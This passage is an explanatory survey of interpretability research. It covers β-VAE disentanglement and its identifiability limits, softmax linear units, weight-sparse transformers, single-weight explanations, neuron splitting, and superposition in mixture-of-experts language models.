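This penalty is zero when *μ* = 0 and *σ* = 1 for every image, in which case the coordinate is pure noise. When *μ* = 2 and *σ* = 0.1, the penalty is about 3.8. An ordinary VAE has *β* = 1, and a β-VAE usually has a larger value, so each piece of information must improve the reconstruction by more to outweigh the penalty.

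When the encoder and decoder are linear and the reconstruction error is half the squared difference, the network uses a coordinate for a factor only if the factor accounts for more than *β* units of variance in the image. A factor with variance 3 gets a coordinate when *β* = 1 but not when *β* = 4.

Averaged over all images, the KL term equals the information the coordinates carry about the image plus the difference between the coordinates' overall distribution and a set of independent bell curves. Raising *β* therefore discourages coordinates from depending on each other, but it also makes reconstructions less detailed. Several later methods penalise only the dependence.

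Scoring disentanglement requires data with known factors. Higgins and colleagues took pairs of images that shared one factor, averaged the absolute difference in each coordinate of the network's representation over many pairs, and trained a linear classifier to identify the shared factor from these averages. The classifier can combine coordinates, so it may succeed even if no single coordinate tracks the factor.

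A later score, the mutual information gap, compares the two coordinates that carry the most information about a factor. Suppose there are eight equally common sizes, so specifying one takes 3 bits. If the best coordinate carries 2.4 bits about size and the next best carries 0.6, the gap is (2.4 − 0.6)/3 = 0.6. Spreading size over two coordinates lowers the score, but it can stay high when one coordinate carries both size and brightness. The score is therefore better at detecting distributed features than at detecting polysemantic coordinates.

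### Why images alone don't determine the factors

Suppose a set of images varies only in size, *s*, and brightness, *b*, which are independent and each follow a standard bell curve. Now define two mixtures:

*u* = (*s* − *b*)/√2

*v* = (*s* + *b*)/√2

*u* and *v* are also independent and follow standard bell curves, because rotating a round cloud of points doesn't change its shape. A decoder that first undoes the rotation produces the same images from *u* and *v* as the original decoder does from *s* and *b*. So no number of images is enough to determine which pair generated them.

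*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that this problem is general. Even if the factors don't follow a bell curve, we can stretch each one until it does, rotate them all, and reverse the stretching. The new coordinates have the same distribution as the old ones, but each depends on all the original factors. No unsupervised method can therefore guarantee disentanglement without assumptions about both the model and the data.

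The theorem doesn't rule out a method that works well on the images people care about, so the researchers also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. The random seed and the strength of the penalty generally mattered more than the choice of method. The researchers found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. More disentangled representations also didn't seem to reduce the number of examples needed to learn later tasks. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer account of the work, they added that which representations count as disentangled can depend on the score used.

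### Why VAEs often find the axes anyway

VAEs often put recognisable factors on separate coordinates, which is surprising if rotations are undetectable. Rolinek, Zietlow and Martius explained this in 2019 by the way most VAEs add noise. The encoder chooses a separate noise level for each coordinate but can't correlate the noise across coordinates, so the coordinates become a privileged basis.

Suppose changing size by one unit moves the image by a distance of 4, and changing brightness by one unit moves it by 2 in a perpendicular direction. Size should then be encoded more precisely than brightness, because the same amount of noise in it causes more reconstruction error. With *β* = 1 and half the squared difference as the error, the best noise variances are 1/17 for size and 1/5 for brightness, and the noise adds 2.22 to the loss, counting both the reconstruction error and the KL term. If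 the coordinates are instead *u* and *v*, which each mix size and brightness equally, the best variance is 1/11 for both, and the added loss rises to 2.40. Training therefore favours separate coordinates for size and brightness.

This is consistent with the theorem. If *u* and *v* had been the true factors, the VAE would still have learned *s* and *b*, because the training images would have been the same. Its training favors perpendicular directions with unequal effects on the image, much as principal component analysis does, and these aren't necessarily the factors a person would name. If size and brightness had equally large effects, every rotation would give the same loss.

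Extra information can settle the question:

- **Labels.** A few images with known sizes and brightnesses are enough to rule out the rotation in this example.
- **Pairs.** If two images differ only in size, their difference lies along the size direction. Many such pairs reveal the direction even without any measurements of size.
- **Settings.** Suppose brightness has a variance of 1 in indoor photographs and 4 in outdoor ones. The mixtures *u* and *v* are uncorrelated indoors but correlated outdoors, so they can't be independent factors in both settings. In 2020, Khemakhem and colleagues extended this idea to nonlinear decoders, provided that there are enough sufficiently different settings.
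- **A simpler decoder.** If the decoder is linear and at most one factor follows a bell curve, independent component analysis can recover the factors, apart from their order and scale.

Disentanglement methods mainly address rotation and do little about superposition. Scores that require one coordinate per factor would also penalise a sensible representation of an object's angle, which needs two coordinates.

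### Softmax linear units

Researchers at Anthropic tried to encourage language models to use one neuron per feature by changing the activation function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual function in the MLP layers with

SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*)

Softmax turns a layer's inputs into positive shares that add up to 1, with much larger shares for larger inputs. The layer then multiplies each input by its share, so strongly active neurons suppress the others. A feature concentrated on one neuron passes through almost unchanged, while one spread over several neurons shrinks.

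On its own, SoLU seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. With LayerNorm added after the SoLU, models with up to 50 billion parameters performed as well as ordinary models at most 5% larger or smaller. The table shows what LayerNorm does, leaving out its learned scales and offsets.

| Input to four neurons | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
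|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (4, 0, 4, 0) | (1.96, 0, 1.96, 0) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.37, 0, 0.37, 0) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |

SoLU makes the weak, spread-out pattern in the last row very small, but LayerNorm then scales it up to the same size as the strong pattern above it. A researcher who looks only at the activations before LayerNorm could easily miss the weak pattern, even though later layers receive it at full strength.

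To measure interpretability, evaluators looked at text that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They had one or two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, they succeeded for about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary ones. In the 64-layer model, the figures were 42% and 33%. With 60 neurons per model, the difference is only about five neurons, which could be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so SoLU accounts for only part of the improvement.

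The test also considers only strong activations, and Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about it for this reason. A network under pressure to use each neuron's large activations for a single feature can represent other features with small ones. The researchers had already found signs of this in a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand examples across the neuron's whole range of activation. After LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but we would expect this pattern if LayerNorm were restoring hidden features.

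SoLU weakens the effect of rotation by favoring features that line up with neurons, but it doesn't remove the reasons for superposition. The models performed worse without LayerNorm and recovered when it was added, which is modest evidence that they benefit from storing features in superposition. But LayerNorm may have helped simply by making training easier, which was the original reason for adding it.

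### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restricted the connections between neurons instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the team at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. The models started dense and gradually became sparser, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The team also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network to be nonzero.

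Sparse weights give the residual stream a privileged basis. In most of the models, the stream had 2,048 coordinates. If a neuron reads just one of them, a random rotation of the stream would spread that connection over all 2,048, which the limit on nonzero weights doesn't allow. Training therefore favors keeping each feature on a few coordinates. The models can also have more neurons for the same number of nonzero weights, which reduces the need for features to share neurons.

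Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right kind of quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it with every other unit fixed at its average activation. Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same overall prediction loss. Removing only the circuit from the sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task.

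The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and nine connections. An early MLP layer produces one signal for any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second, so the model can close the string with a matching mark.

Another circuit predicts how many square brackets should close a list. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause the model to treat a nested list as a flat one. The full model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting behavior on new inputs is better evidence for an explanation than just finding a small circuit. But the researchers hand-picked three circuits that looked simple, and each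 took about a day of work.

Small circuits also exist in ordinary models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that about 200 MLP neurons were enough for verb agreement. That circuit isn't directly comparable to the ones in the sparse models, because it selected only MLP neurons and left the attention layers working normally, while the sparse models' circuits include attention and individual connections.

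The main disadvantage of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, for both training and use. Current chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights break up those blocks. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. At a fixed model size, fewer nonzero weights gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger with the same number of nonzero weights gave smaller circuits and better predictions.

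The researchers therefore tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into the dense model's and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar test on a different feature had a weaker effect, and they describe both results as preliminary.

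Even in the sparse models, some features were spread over several units that also had other functions, especially in more complex tasks. Weight sparsity therefore counteracts rotation and reduces superposition without eliminating it. It also doesn't prevent redundancy. In the bracket circuit, a second attention layer largely repeated the computation of the first.

### Can a single weight be explained?

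A weight with a clear role in one circuit may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested individual MLP weights on text like each model's training data. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short programs to identify those places from the nearby words.

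To test a program, the researchers restored the removed weight only at the positions where the program predicted it mattered, and then only at the other positions. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it at the predicted positions leaves an increase of 0.002, the program accounts for 80% of the effect. If restoring it at the other positions leaves an increase of 0.009, only 10% of the effect comes from positions the program missed. A weight passed if the first figure was at least 75% and the second at most 25%. The program also had to select no more than half of all positions, because otherwise a program that selected every position would score perfectly.

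They tested the sparse code model from Gao and colleagues and two models with the same architecture, one sparse and one dense, that Drori had trained on simple stories. They also tested Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. The percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
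| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories give the fairest comparison, and the sparse one had about six times as many reliably explained weights. Part of this gap may arise because removing one weight from a dense model seldom changes the loss by as much as 0.0001, which leaves little for a description to predict. Among weights in the sparse models with effects at least that large, about a quarter passed reliably.

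Most nonzero weights failed the test even in the sparse models. Some may still have a clear role that the test can't detect, because the language model was given only eight tokens on either side of each affected position. For example, a weight that tracks how deeply a list is nested may depend on a bracket much further back.

### More neurons with the same number of weights

In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) split each neuron of a partly trained network into several new ones, each with a different part of the original neuron's inputs. The new neurons need extra output weights, so the researchers set the network's smallest weights to zero to keep the total number of nonzero weights the same, then continue training.

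Suppose a network has to detect whether inputs 1 to 4 are all on or inputs 5 to 8 are all on. One neuron could add up all eight inputs, subtract 3 and apply a ReLU. Splitting it gives two neurons that each do the same for one group of four inputs.

| Inputs that are on | Correct answer | One neuron | Two neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | Yes | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | Yes | 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 2, 5, 6 | No | 1 | 0, 0 |

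The single neuron can't distinguish half of each group from one complete group, but the two smaller neurons can, although they have the same eight input weights between them.

Kong and colleagues trained networks on larger tasks of this kind. With eight groups and eight neurons, the original network was 78.7% accurate. Splitting each neuron in two raised accuracy to 99.4% when each group's inputs stayed together and to 88.7% when the inputs were divided at random. Keeping groups together requires knowing the features in advance, so the random result is more relevant to real data.

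Random splitting works because it breaks up collisions faster than it breaks up features. Two groups of four inputs collide completely in a neuron only if it receives all eight. Halving each neuron's inputs makes this about 2⁸ = 256 times less likely, so with twice as many neurons, the expected number of such collisions falls by a factor of 128. The expected number of neurons that receive one whole group falls by a factor of only about eight, but even that is a problem in a network with few neurons. With eight neurons split into random halves, there is about a 40% chance that no neuron receives all four of a group's inputs, which may be why random splitting did worse.

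After splitting, features had more capacity, as Scherlis and colleagues define it, and the neurons' weights usually overlapped less. Accuracy tended to improve most where these measures improved most. Networks with the same number of neurons and weights, but without separate inputs for each new neuron, generally did worse, which supports the idea that reducing collisions matters, not just adding neurons.

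Splitting also improved image classifiers, mostly when they had few neurons for the task. It doubled accuracy in some tests on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 kinds of object. But grouping inputs by estimated features worked no better than splitting them randomly, and the researchers didn't test transformers or whether people could interpret the resulting neurons. Splitting directly reduces superposition caused by a shortage of neurons, but it does little about the other causes, and a new neuron can still mix any features that share its inputs.

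### Mixtures of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router picks the few small MLPs, or experts, that process each token. In 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition* predicted that such models would have less superposition. Sparse features can share ordinary neurons because those neurons are available for every input. An expert's neurons are not used on most inputs, so they have less spare capacity for extra features to share. A mixture-of-experts model can also have many more neurons for the same amount of computation, which reduces the need for sharing.

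Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested the prediction with toy models that had to store 100 features in a total of 20 dimensions. The ordinary model stored the most features per dimension. Dividing the dimensions among 4, 10 and then 20 experts reduced this number each time, which means less superposition. With the same total number of parameters, the ordinary model also reconstructed its inputs best, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Real mixtures of experts usually have more parameters than ordinary models that use the same amount of computation, which may make up for the worse reconstruction.

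In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested the prediction on real language models. They fitted *k*-sparse probes for 58 features, such as parts of speech and types of code, to 12 models. In mixtures of experts, probes using one neuron were often nearly as good as probes using 64, while in ordinary models single-neuron probes did much worse. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about one billion parameters per token, did better than the ordinary OLMo-7B, which uses seven billion. Single-neuron probes also worked better in models that activated a smaller share of their experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates about 6%, did better than Mixtral-8x7B, which activates 25%.

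These results fit the prediction, but the method favours mixtures of experts. Herbst and colleagues reported the best layer for each feature, and in a mixture also the best expert. OLMoE has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers, so the search covered 1,024 expert networks, compared with 32 layers in OLMo-7B. Some of the advantage could come from more chances to find a good neuron. Each expert's probes also used only the tokens that the router sent to it. If the router has already separated code from ordinary prose, a neuron that distinguishes two kinds of code can look cleaner than it would on all text. A fairer test would choose the expert and neuron on one set of tokens and score them on every token in another, counting the neuron as zero whenever its expert is inactive.

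They also found that whole experts often have a role that a person can describe. A language model wrote a one-sentence label for each expert in selected layers of three models, and a second language model used each label to distinguish text that activated that expert from text that activated others. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8. One expert, for example, helps close brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting documents. A label can describe an expert well even if the expert's individual neurons have several meanings.

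The case that mixture-of-experts models have less superposition is therefore good in toy models and promising but unsettled in language models. The prediction applies only to the neurons inside the experts. All the experts still read from and write to the same residual stream, so routing doesn't remove the pressure to store many features in the stream's limited dimensions, and it doesn't align those features with the stream's individual coordinates.
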